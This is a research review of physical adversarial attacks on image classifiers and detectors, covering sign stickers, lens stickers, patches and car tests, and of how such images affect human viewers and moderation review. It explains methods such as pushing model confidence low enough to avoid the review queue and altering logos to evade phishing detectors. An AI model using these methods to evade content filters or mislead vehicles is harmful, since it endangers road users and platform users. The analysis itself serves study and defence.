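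Athalye and colleagues optimised flat images over rotation, scale, brightness, noise and position. Inception v3 gave the chosen label 96.4% of the time across 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each under 1,000 random transformations. For solid objects, they treated the surface colours as the image and viewing the object as the transformation. They 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and took 100 photographs of each from various viewpoints.

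| Object | Chosen label | Photographs given the chosen label | Another wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | Rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | Espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

A bystander would still recognise a turtle and a baseball, though Athalye and colleagues say some of their perturbations are noticeable. They had full access to Inception v3 and tested no other model.

These results show that a change of viewpoint does not necessarily defeat an attack. They provide less evidence about distance, the main point of Lu and colleagues' argument. In the simulation used to design the objects, the camera's distance varied by only a fifth, while a car's camera may record a sign from 40 metres and then from five. The method also does not guarantee that the attack will work in conditions the attacker left out, and covering more conditions generally requires a larger perturbation.

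### Patches and spectacle frames

In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues applied the same method to a printed sticker. They averaged over backgrounds and the sticker's position, size and rotation, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they placed the sticker beside the banana, the model labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

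Brown and colleagues believe the patch works because a classifier has to choose one label for a picture that may contain several things. The patch contains stronger evidence for "toaster" than a real toaster would. If they are right, an object detector should report an extra toaster and still find the banana, although they did not test this.

Brown and colleagues had full access to five ImageNet networks, including VGG-16. In digital tests, patches made on four of the networks also worked on the fifth, and much better than a picture of a real toaster. The printed patch had some effect on another company's phone app, but only when it filled a large part of the image. Brown and colleagues expected people who saw the patch to take it for art. They also made a version disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign, which kept much of its effect.

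Face recognition is an easier setting for an attacker, who can stand still and look into the camera. In 2016, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues printed patterned glasses frames that made a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. According to Athalye and colleagues, the attackers collected head-on photographs and searched for one pattern that worked on all of them. Lu and colleagues report that the attack had versions with and without access to the model, and that the wearer could pass for a particular person or just avoid recognition. Brown and colleagues note that each pair of glasses was made for one face and one orientation.

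To a guard, the wearer would look like someone in unusual glasses. The frames cover few of the image's pixels but can change them greatly, so the pattern can be obvious without looking suspicious.

Sharif and colleagues also dealt with printing errors, using a penalty that Eykholt and colleagues later adopted. To calculate it, the attacker multiplies each pattern colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce, then adds up the products for the whole pattern. A colour that the printer can match exactly contributes zero, so the search moves towards printable colours.

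### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues attacked two road-sign classifiers they had trained themselves, one mainly on American signs and one mainly on German signs. Like EOT, their method averages over viewing conditions, but it uses real photographs of signs at different distances and angles as well as simulated changes. A mask confines the perturbation to chosen areas of the sign, so the attacker can print the perturbation as a few stickers.

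The researchers altered stop signs so that the networks would classify them as speed limit signs of 45 or 80. They photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some signs from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame.

| Change to the stop sign | Network | Chosen label, fixed positions | Chosen label, moving car |
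|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign, with faint changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers reading "LOVE" and "HATE" | American | 66.67% | – |
| Black and white stickers like abstract art | German | 80% | 87.5% |

The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers fooled the classifier from every position tested at 15 feet or more, but failed at four of the five angles tested at 5 feet. A moving car that first read the sign correctly at 5 feet would probably have too little time to react. The stickers look like ordinary graffiti, which Eykholt and colleagues argue people ignore, but they did not survey any passers-by.

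In these tests, the attacker had full access to the classifier, and the researchers left attacks on unknown models as an open question. They also cropped each sign out of the picture by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the American network gave the attacker's chosen label 70% of the time and the German one 60%, but the networks still misread 90% and 100% of the signs, respectively.

A car needs a detector to find the sign, because no person crops the picture first. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that these stickers did not fool existing detectors. Eykholt and colleagues replied that an improved version of their method did. Lu, Sibai and Fabry, from the group that had reported the negative result, then published a successful attack of their own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). It fooled two standard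 detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, and also worked with physical objects, but it needed large perturbations. This showed that physical attacks on detectors were possible, though harder than attacks on classifiers.

### A sticker on the lens

An attacker who can reach the camera doesn't need to touch the sign. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small coloured dots on transparent film and stuck it over the lens. Such a dot is far out of focus, so it appears as a faint, blurred spot. For a pixel with value x and a dot of colour γ, the camera records approximately

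(1 − α) · x + α · γ

where α is largest at the centre of the spot and fades towards its edge. The researchers photographed 50 real dots to find out how strong and how wide the spots would be, and then searched only for positions and colours that they could print. Printing smaller dots doesn't produce finer patterns, because below a certain size the spot becomes fainter without getting smaller.

Researchers with full access to ResNet-50 made five six-dot stickers, each meant to make the network mistake one kind of object for another, such as a keyboard for a mouse. They filmed 1,000 frames with each sticker. The network gave the intended wrong label in 43% to 61% of frames, and the correct label in 27% on average. The study gives no results for the same scenes without a sticker. The network recognised only 85% of keyboards and 64% of street signs in ordinary test photographs, so the stickers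 did not cause all of the errors.

A person looking at the keyboard would see nothing unusual, but someone who inspected the camera could find the sticker. Li and colleagues think viewers of the video would mistake the spots for dust, though they did not test this. They reported no results on other networks.

### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system. Its altered speed limit signs, made without access to the car's classifier, consistently fooled the car in real driving. A later test on several cars had much less success.

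Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from the cars by putting patterned patches on the signs. Anyone standing nearby would see the patches. They used Eykholt and colleagues' method and two later ones, SIB and FTE, and computed each attack on two surrogate detectors. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The researchers did three drives for each combination.

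In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, the attack hid the stop sign in all three runs. Both involved the same car, which still recognised every attacked speed limit sign. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported transfer rates of 18.9% to 89.8%. FTE, which had the highest reported rate and had already fooled one commercial car, failed on all four cars.

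Three runs cannot rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that succeeds half the time would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The researchers also had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code, but in most tests with full access, their versions performed at least nearly as well as the originals.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all the cars sold by five brands, but they tested only four of those brands and one car model from each. Other models from the same brand may use different systems.

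#### How sign memory changes the result

Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed its location. In one test, they displayed a sign in view of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. These three cars still registered the sign every time. Ordinary object tracking usually keeps a detection for less than three seconds.

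To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work during the whole approach, because one successful detection is enough for the car to store the sign. To make a false sign appear, the attack has to work only once. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each long enough for the car to store a sign, and that the attack works in each with probability p. If the stretches are independent,

probability of hiding a real sign = pᵐ

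probability of creating a false sign = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

With p = 0.8 and m = 5, the attacker hides a real sign 33% of the time and creates a false one more than 99.9% of the time. The success rate averaged over frames is 80% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues printed stop-sign attacks, measured them outdoors against research detectors, and then applied a version of this formula to them. The columns headed "other models" show average results across six detectors that the attacks were not designed for.

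| Hiding attack | Full access, average over frames | Full access, with sign memory | Other models, average over frames | Other models, with sign memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

With sign memory, an attack that hides a sign can fail because it is weak at one range of distances. The method of Eykholt and colleagues worked in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Sign memory helps attacks that create false signs. With memory, SIB's false stop signs had an estimated success rate of 87.6% with full access to the model and 64.2% on other models.

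The formula multiplies the probabilities that a patch fools the detector over each stretch, which assumes that the stretches are independent. If a patch that fools the detector at one distance is also likely to fool it at the next, the formula underestimates the patch's chance of staying hidden.

Sign memory cannot fully explain why the attacks failed on commercial cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car fooled had it. The test speed may also have mattered. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 mph. The cars therefore had many more chances to detect the sign, and attacks that hide a sign might work better at normal speeds.

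### A 2026 trial of depth perception

Some physical attacks affect neither the label nor the detection of an object. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes an attack on systems that use two cameras to judge distance. Such a system finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted sideways. The distance is

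Z = f · B / s

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels.

Repeated patterns make the matching ambiguous. If f is 1,000 and the cameras are 0.12 metres apart, an object 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels. If its stripes repeat every four pixels, the system may match a stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 16 or 8 pixels. The object then seems to be 7.5 or 15 metres away.

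The researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, visible to any driver behind it. The test vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The weakness appeared in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, which suggests that an attacker may not need access to a particular model. Fences and other regular structures can cause the same error by accident. The researchers have also developed defences for both conventional and AI systems, and will present the study in November. The university's announcement gives no success rates, so the attack cannot be compared with those on signs.

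### From one frame to an accident

Most of the classification experiments measured whether a model gave a wrong answer about a single frame, even when the pictures came from a moving car. An attack on a vehicle requires such errors, but they don't predict what the vehicle will do.

An attack fools a vehicle's perception only if the error persists after the system processes a series of frames. Eykholt and colleagues expected a car to take a majority vote across frames, so errors in 84.8% of them would be enough. If the car remembers signs it has already detected, even a much higher error rate may fail to hide a sign. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that object tracking makes attacks on self-driving cars harder, but that carefully designed ones still succeed. Wang and colleagues measured success at the vehicle level by checking whether the car displayed the sign when it should.

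An accident also requires the car or its driver to act on the error while something is in the way. A driver who sees a stop sign covered in stickers can still stop, even if the dashboard doesn't show the sign. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack hides the sign from the car on 10% of approaches, the driver also misses it on 10% of those, and another car is crossing 5% of the time. There would be one collision in 2,000 approaches. When a car brakes by itself, the driver doesn't also have to make a mistake, so the Florida result could matter more than a sign missing from a display. Even then, a sudden stop is dangerous mainly when another vehicle is following closely.

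## Whether adversarial images mislead human observers

Perturbations computed on ordinary networks slightly bias people's choices towards the attacker's target label, even with unlimited viewing time, but they rarely make anyone name the wrong object. Those computed on adversarially trained networks can change what most people report seeing, but only when they are well above the usual size limits.

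### Forced choices and flipped perturbations

People who look at an altered photograph of a cat will nearly always say "cat", so asking them to name the object would miss a weak effect. Researchers therefore use forced choice, in which participants must pick from a fixed set of answers. With two options, guessing gives 50% on average. If many people's answers consistently depart from 50%, something in the images is influencing them, even if they feel they are guessing.

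Researchers can also make the task harder by showing the picture for less than a tenth of a second and immediately replacing it with a mask. The mask is a series of high-contrast random patterns that cuts short the brain's processing of the picture. People then make mistakes even on clean images, so a small rise in the error rate becomes measurable.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so a higher error rate on attacked images does not by itself show that the attack works on people as it does on networks. To control for this, researchers also test people on the same picture with the perturbation flipped upside down. The flipped version has the same size and texture, so it should reduce image quality about as much, but its light and dark areas no longer line up with features such as a cat's ears and eyes. In an invented example, people misread 10% of clean images, 15% with the flipped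 perturbation and 21% with the original one. Noise in general would account for five percentage points of the increase, and the perturbation's alignment with the picture would account for the other six.

However, a perturbation computed for one photograph may affect people's answers more than its flipped copy does only because it better hides the parts that distinguish a cat from a dog. Showing that it pulls people towards a particular answer requires a further test in which hiding the true object could not favour either option.

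### A fraction of a second to look

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) ran both tests on 38 people. Each session used one pair of classes: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbages. Pictures usually appeared for 63 milliseconds, followed by ten 20-millisecond masks.

The researchers computed the perturbations using ten networks at once, with an ℓ∞ limit of 32 out of 255. They added a blurring stage to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. On two networks not used to make the images, the attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the answers.

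People made more mistakes with the aligned perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by many of the same researchers, gives a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the increase. Accuracy was lower with the aligned perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and class pair (some people did sessions with more than one pair). For spiders and snakes, the difference was only borderline statistically significant.

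The test of direction used images for which neither answer was correct. In a cat-and-dog session, for example, someone might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40 steps, and still have to answer "cat" or "dog". Merely obscuring the aeroplane would not favour either answer. For all three pairs, people chose the attacker's class more often than chance. The effect was significant among quick answers but not among slow ones.

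Elsayed and colleagues deliberately chose a perturbation budget large enough to notice, 32/255, which is four times the common 8/255. They also say that the images generally did not fool people who had no time limit. Their results left open whether the effect depends on both limited viewing time and heavy noise.

### Two copies and no time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues removed both conditions. They showed participants two copies of one photograph side by side, each with a different perturbation, and asked which copy looked more like a given class. Because both copies showed the same object, participants could not answer just by recognising it, and a faint difference could influence their choice.

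Participants viewed the images online for as long as they wanted. Each judged 96 pairs, plus eight easy pairs that served as attention checks. The perturbations came from six networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted, across all four budgets.

| Participants | First copy | Second copy | Example question | Points above 50% |
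|---|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | A cat, perturbed to be more cat-like to the networks | The same cat, perturbed to be less cat-like | Which looks more like a cat? | 3 to 5 |
| 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 5 to 7 |
| 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | The same object, perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? (In other blocks: a truck?) | 5 to 7 |

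Each design has a weakness that another avoids. In the first, the perturbation might sharpen one copy and blur the other. Mirroring the perturbation deals with that, but the aligned copies looked more distorted, so people might have picked whichever copy seemed more damaged. The researchers found no sign that they did. The third design answers this objection best, because people chose differently between the same two copies depending on whether they were asked about cats or trucks. A general preference for the clearer or noisier copy could not explain that difference. The third design's drawback is that the question sounds absurd when both pictures show, say, an omelette.

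The bias grew with perturbation size but was already reliable at two steps, a size that volunteers in the bird experiment rarely spotted. At that size, people in the third test made the choice the attack intended on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the perturbations.

A simple model helps to interpret these figures. Suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a share s of trials and that the rest are coin tosses. The rate of intended choices is then

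s + (1 − s)/2

The human rate of 52% means that s is 4%, while the network rate of 85.3% means that it is about 71%. The perturbation would therefore decide roughly one human choice in 25 and seven network choices in ten. The human lean of two percentage points is detectable only in the average over hundreds of people, not in one person's answers. If the four budgets were spread evenly over the trials, each participant judged 24 pairs at each budget, and a person who guessed every time would typically score about ten points above or below 50%.

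The participants did not mistake the object for something else either. Someone asked which of two omelette pictures looks more like a cat can choose one and still see both as omelettes. Participants had to pick one picture and could not answer "neither", so the result shows only which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like the named category. The networks, by contrast, often gave a single picture a different label after it was altered.

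#### Which networks influence people more

Veerabadran and colleagues also compared convolutional networks with self-attention networks, which relate distant parts of an image directly. Both kinds were trained on the same data, and perturbations from either kind biased people's choices. People made the intended choice on 51.5% of trials with perturbations from convolutional networks and 52.5% with those from self-attention networks. The difference between the two figures could be due to chance.

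In a more sensitive test, 396 people saw one copy from each kind of network, both perturbed towards the same class with a budget of 16 steps. They preferred the self-attention copy 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. Its perturbations followed edges in the picture more closely. People tended to prefer the copy with the stronger edges, but the correlation was weak (0.16), so edges explain little of the preference. The result still suggests that people respond to faint structure in a perturbation rather than to noise as such.

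### Whether people can guess the model's label

An older dispute concerns images that people would not normally name. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told participants that a machine had labeled images in surprising ways and asked them to guess which label it had assigned. In one version they asked "What is this?" instead. The images included patterns that a search algorithm had made from scratch, such as a golden blob that a network labeled a bagel. They also included the digits with altered pixels from Papernot and colleagues and renderings of the 3D objects from Athalye and colleagues.

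In the first experiment, 98% of participants chose the machine's label more often than chance. When all 48 possible labels were on the screen, 88% still did so. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images, even misleading ones.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected that these percentages count everyone who beats chance, however slightly. In the version with 48 labels and 48 images, guessing produces one match on average, so a participant with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine, as did half of those with exactly one. By this rule, about 45% of participants guessing at random would count as agreeing. The reanalysis instead uses the average share of images on which people and the machine chose the same label.

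| Images | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns made from scratch, with a random alternative | 2 labels | 74.18% | 50% |
| The same patterns, with the machine's second choice | 2 labels | 61.59% | 50% |
| The same patterns, with every label | 48 labels | 10.12% | 2.08% |
| Coloured static | 8 images | 28.97% | 12.5% |
| Digits with altered pixels, original digit excluded | 9 digits | 16% | 11.11% |
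| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 labels | 73.49% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered surfaces | 2 labels | 59.55% | 50% |

People agreed with the machine on 10.12% of the images, nearly five times the rate expected by chance, which supports the claim that people and networks pick up some of the same features. But they disagreed on about nine in ten, which counts against saying that people and networks classify the images alike.

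Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether this agreement depends on the alternative labels. In one example, a network classified a pattern containing a glowing orange curve as a volcano. When the other three labels were random, people could choose "volcano" because nothing else on the list was orange. When the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp, which share that feature, the curve gave people little help in choosing. Over ten such images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%.

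Agreement also depended on which image was chosen for each class. For the same ten classes, it was well above chance on the pattern that earlier participants had judged most like the class and below chance on the one they had judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. The researchers also generated new static-like images by following a network's gradient from random noise. People could not match any of these images to its label more often than chance. Choosing patterns that at least nine of ten networks classified alike did not help either, and agreement fell below chance with competing labels.

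The test was hard because the researchers picked the competing labels by eye for their resemblance to the pattern, so people relying on colour and outline were likely to score near chance. People could still have seen something in the images. The result shows only that what they saw was too general to single out the network's answer, and Dujmović and colleagues have the stronger evidence on this narrower point.

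The dispute has less bearing on deception than the title *Humans can decipher adversarial images* might suggest. Zhou and Firestone distinguish resembling a thing from appearing to be that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. They also doubted that people could identify the network's wrong label from the faintest perturbations, such as one that changes the label from "panda" to "gibbon". The later experiments with two copies suggest that even faint perturbations affect people's choices, but only very slightly. Menn and colleagues go further, claiming that the features a targeted attack adds can make people misclassify an image too. Their test could not confirm this, because participants never saw the photographs.

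### Perturbations made with robust models

The experiments described so far all found a weak effect on people, and most used perturbations made with ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found a much stronger effect using adversarially trained networks, which they call "robustified".

This is probably because such a network relies less on non-robust features, so an attack has to alter features that people are more likely to use too. The perturbation then looks more like parts of another animal than like noise.

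The researchers used PGD to alter photographs from nine classes, such as dogs, birds and crabs. The 119 online participants saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each, without a mask, and then chose one of the nine classes with no time limit. When the perturbation had an ℓ2 budget of 30 and came from a network trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3, about 90% of answers named a class other than the original. When the attack aimed for a particular class, people chose that class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

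The effect also held for photographs from outside the network's usual collection, with people choosing the intended class 55% of the time for pictures from the internet and social media. Mixing in a real photograph of the intended class, within the same perturbation budget, hardly changed their answers. Display times from 100 to 800 milliseconds gave much the same results as 200 milliseconds.

#### How large these changes are

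Gaziv and colleagues describe a budget of 30 as low because people's answers withstand random noise of that size, and because two unrelated ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. By the standards of attack research, it is large. Their images have 150,528 values, so the root mean square change is

30 / √150,528 ≈ 0.077

or about 20 steps out of 255. Moving every value by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 size of only 12.2. An ℓ2 budget also lets the attacker concentrate the change. A budget of 30 would be enough to turn a black square of 17 × 17 pixels white, or to draw a fainter shape over a larger area.

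The table lists these results with the earlier ones. Entries in the last column can't be compared directly because the experiments used different tasks.

| Study | Source of the perturbation | Size of change | Viewing conditions | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | Ordinary networks | Up to 32 steps | 63 ms, then a mask | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped version |
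| Veerabadran and colleagues | Ordinary networks | Up to 2 steps | Two copies, no time limit | Intended copy chosen on 52% of trials |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Ordinary network | About 20 steps (root mean square) | 200 ms | Almost none |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Adversarially trained network | About 20 steps (root mean square) | 200 ms | About 90% of answers no longer named the original class |

The last two rows are the most informative because they differ only in the network, so the size of the change alone does not explain why people change their answers. Size still matters, since the rate at which people chose the intended class first passed 10% at an ℓ2 budget of about 9. That budget is smaller than a change of 8/255 to every value, so a weak version of the effect may occur at the sizes researchers use to test defences. The budget is still far larger than an attack on an ordinary network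 needs.

The study measured what people reported and did not test whether they noticed the alterations to the picture. Judging by the bird experiment, most people would probably notice them at a budget of 30 if they had time to look.

These people may not have been misled at all. If a photograph of a dog now contains enough of a bird for most viewers to answer "bird", one could say that the picture has become ambiguous, or even that it now shows a bird. Elsayed and colleagues avoided this difficulty by treating the judgement of a viewer with unlimited time as the truth. Gaziv and colleagues tested viewing times of no more than 800 milliseconds, so their results cannot distinguish a brief error from a lasting change in what the picture shows. The distinction may matter little to an attacker. A filter that labels the picture "bird", as most of its users do, has not failed in the same way as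 one that misses plainly visible nudity.

### Later work, to 2026

Several later studies use robust networks to influence people, though not always to deceive them. *L-WISE* (2024) reverses the attack by perturbing a picture to make it a clearer example of its true class, to help people learn to tell difficult categories apart. The study raises the question of whether such changes bring out features already in the picture or add new ones, which matters if the pictures are used for training people.

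*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability* (2025) generates images near the border between two classes, where people disagree, and selects some to steer a particular person's answer. In its experiment with natural images, fitting a model to one individual improved its predictions by only about 2%, so there was little personal variation to exploit. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) uses perturbations too faint for people to detect, but it studies models of brain activity and does not test viewers' judgements.

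In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against the idea that robust networks now see much as people do, which the strong results with these networks could suggest. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures from scratch, each designed so that two adversarially trained networks would confidently disagree about it. For example, one might call a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the same two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

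People mostly agreed with one another. The majority answer of the other nine viewers predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time. Each of the four networks matched people's choices on only 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. Even when all ten viewers gave the same answer, the networks did no better than chance.

The two networks gave opposite answers to every picture, so a person who disagreed with one always agreed with the other. The average agreement across the four networks therefore had to be about 50%, whatever people answered. The design could still have shown that one network was much closer to people than the others, but none was. In a simulation, a network that shared people's category boundaries matched them about 86% of the time.

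Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the pictures, give a fairer measure of the general gap between networks and people. They agreed with individual people on 67.3% of judgements, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The networks most resistant to attacks agreed with people no more often than the rest did.

The two sets of findings are compatible because adversarial training makes a network rely more on features that people also use, but does not give it the same boundaries between classes. Perturbations designed to fool such a network can change people's answers, but people can also agree on a different answer from the network's when it confidently misclassifies an image. An attacker who wanted to mislead both would therefore have to test the images on people.

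### A person with time and one image

Someone checking an image normally has a single copy and at least several seconds to look at it. The closest test of these conditions is a follow-up by Veerabadran and colleagues, in which 50 people classified images of cats and dogs one at a time with no time limit. At a budget of 32 steps, they misclassified 13.5% of images with the aligned perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. The researchers acknowledge that some of this 4.6 percentage point difference may come from noise covering the parts that distinguish the animals. People made relatively few errors in a similar task at 16 steps.

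At the perturbation budgets usual in attack research, a person who looks carefully at one picture of a familiar object will very probably name it correctly, even when an ordinary network does not. The slight bias in the paired tests would matter only if the picture were already borderline. Changes made with a robust network are a greater concern, but participants in these experiments had at most 800 milliseconds to look at them. A careful viewer with more time might recognise both the original animal and the signs of tampering.

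The participants also chose among everyday classes such as cats, trucks and bottles, which are obvious in a clean image. It is harder to judge whether a growth is malignant or a picture breaks a platform's rules, so a small bias could matter more in those cases. Professional training might reduce the effect, or increase it by making people more sensitive to faint detail.

Elsayed and colleagues, and later Veerabadran and colleagues, raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person seem more or less trustworthy. A shift of two percentage points might matter across millions of viewers, but neither study tested impressions of character, and judgments of whether an image looks like a cat are poor evidence about trust. None of the experiments showed participants a confident but wrong classification from the model, which reviewers often see on screen.

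## Professional reviewers and attacked images

A person who looks carefully at an attacked image will usually see what it shows, but an attacker can still defeat human review. The image may never reach a reviewer, or the reviewer may accept the model's wrong answer. An attacker can also falsify the content, so that even a careful reading leads to the wrong conclusion, or trigger so many false alarms that reviewers cannot keep up. Researchers have tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice and falsified scans. Most of the evidence on skipped review and overloaded reviewers comes from how review systems work and from simple arithmetic.

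### Images that never reach a reviewer

Large platforms show their reviewers only part of what users post. According to *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), a study of attacks on text moderation, software usually labels each post safe or unsafe, and people review the posts it labels with low confidence, along with high-risk and contested cases.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how one company decides which web pages a security analyst should check. The company looks for phishing pages, which imitate a well-known brand to trick people into giving away passwords or money. It treats a page as phishing if its software is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, and as harmless if confidence is low. Only pages in between go into a queue for an analyst to inspect.

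Under a rule like this, an attacker does best by making the model confidently wrong. Suppose a filter blocks images that score above 0.8 for nudity, passes those below 0.3 and queues the rest for review. If the attack stops once the score drops below 0.8, the image goes to a person, who will see at once what it shows. The attacker can avoid review by continuing until the score reaches 0.1. The κ setting in the Carlini and Wagner attack makes this possible, but the image has to be changed more.

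The number of images that reviewers see can matter far more than how well they judge them. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful images and 300 evade the filter. If reviewers see a randomly chosen share r of the unflagged images and recognise a share c of the harmful ones among them, the number left is

300 × (1 − r × c)

If 300 harmful images evade the filter, and reviewers see 1% of unflagged images and catch 90% of the harmful ones they see, about 297 harmful images remain. If reviewers see every unflagged image, 30 remain. At the 1% rate, perfect reviewers would still leave 297, while improving the filter so that only 200 harmful images evade it would leave about 198.

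Few platforms could review every image. If those 1,000 harmful images were among a million uploads, and the filter flagged no harmless ones, reviewers would have to look at 999,300 images to find 270, or about 3,700 for each one found. Randomly checking 1% of the images would be no more efficient. User complaints are a better way to choose which images to review. If they brought 40% of the 300 images to a reviewer, 192 would remain. Complaints don't help when the people who see the image want it, as buyers of banned goods do.

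People are reviewing a shrinking share of moderation cases at Meta. The Tech Portal's *Meta to use AI for content moderation, reducing reliance on third-party vendors* (2026) reports that the company's contract moderators checked content that had already been flagged, and that Meta is now moving much of this work to AI and keeping people for complex cases. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, citing the Financial Times, reports that language models replaced roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta plans to raise this share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

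Meta says its language models make 13% fewer errors than people and catch 10% more violations. Even if that is true of ordinary posts, an average error rate is a poor guide to how a model performs under deliberate attack, because an attacker looks for images that the model gets wrong and a person would get right.

### Users as the last reviewers

If an image gets past the filter and no reviewer sees it, only its recipients can still object. Researchers have studied this situation most closely for phishing, where the attack fails if the victim recognises the page as fake.

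Some phishing detectors use a page's logo to identify the brand that the page imitates. In *Attacking logo-based phishing detectors with adversarial perturbations*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network to alter logos so that such detectors would not recognise them. The most effective version of the network fooled each tested detector, including those it was not trained against, on at least 42% of logos.

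The researchers then gave 30 students five seconds to rate the similarity of each pair of logos, from 1 (different) to 5 (similar). The students gave a 4 or 5 in 95% of ratings for identical pairs and 66% for pairs with an altered logo. A larger survey of 287 online workers is hard to interpret, because the paper defines 5 as similar but treats averages below 3 as evidence of similarity. Both surveys showed the original logo beside the altered one. A phishing victim has no original for comparison, but does see the rest of the page, which may reveal the fraud.

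Draganovic and colleagues showed 126 people screenshots of whole web pages, 18 of them real phishing pages that had got past the company's stricter threshold and two of them genuine. They did not mention phishing to the participants, who rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a page of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five averaged about 4.5.

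People with IT expertise were no more sceptical than others about the first four pages. Over the last ten, their average agreement was 3.65, compared with 4.10 for people who used IT only when necessary or for entertainment. The most obvious fakes came last, so the experts may have become more suspicious as they went along, or the later fakes may just have been easier for them to spot. The wording of the question probably also raised the ratings, since someone could agree that a page showed Netflix without considering whether it was genuine.

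The experiment had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison, so it cannot show whether evading the detector made a page more or less convincing to people. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, made that comparison with 470 people, who knew the study was about phishing. Along with genuine pages, half saw unaltered phishing pages and half saw phishing pages that had evaded a detector.

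| Phishing page | Share recognised as phishing |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| Altered by the researchers, with typing errors | 85% |
| Altered by the researchers in three other ways | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded a commercial detector | 63% |

Apart from the typing errors, the researchers' changes made no significant difference, and people seldom mentioned them. Of 89 comments on pages with an added background image, only three mentioned the background. But the researchers made these pages to evade software that reads a page's code rather than its appearance. The real pages are better evidence about image attacks because they had evaded a detector that compares how pages look. Some did so with blurred logos or background patterns. People recognised these pages as phishing more often than unaltered phishing pages, so evading the detector seems to have made the pages less convincing.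 Even so, people who were looking for phishing missed more than a third of them.

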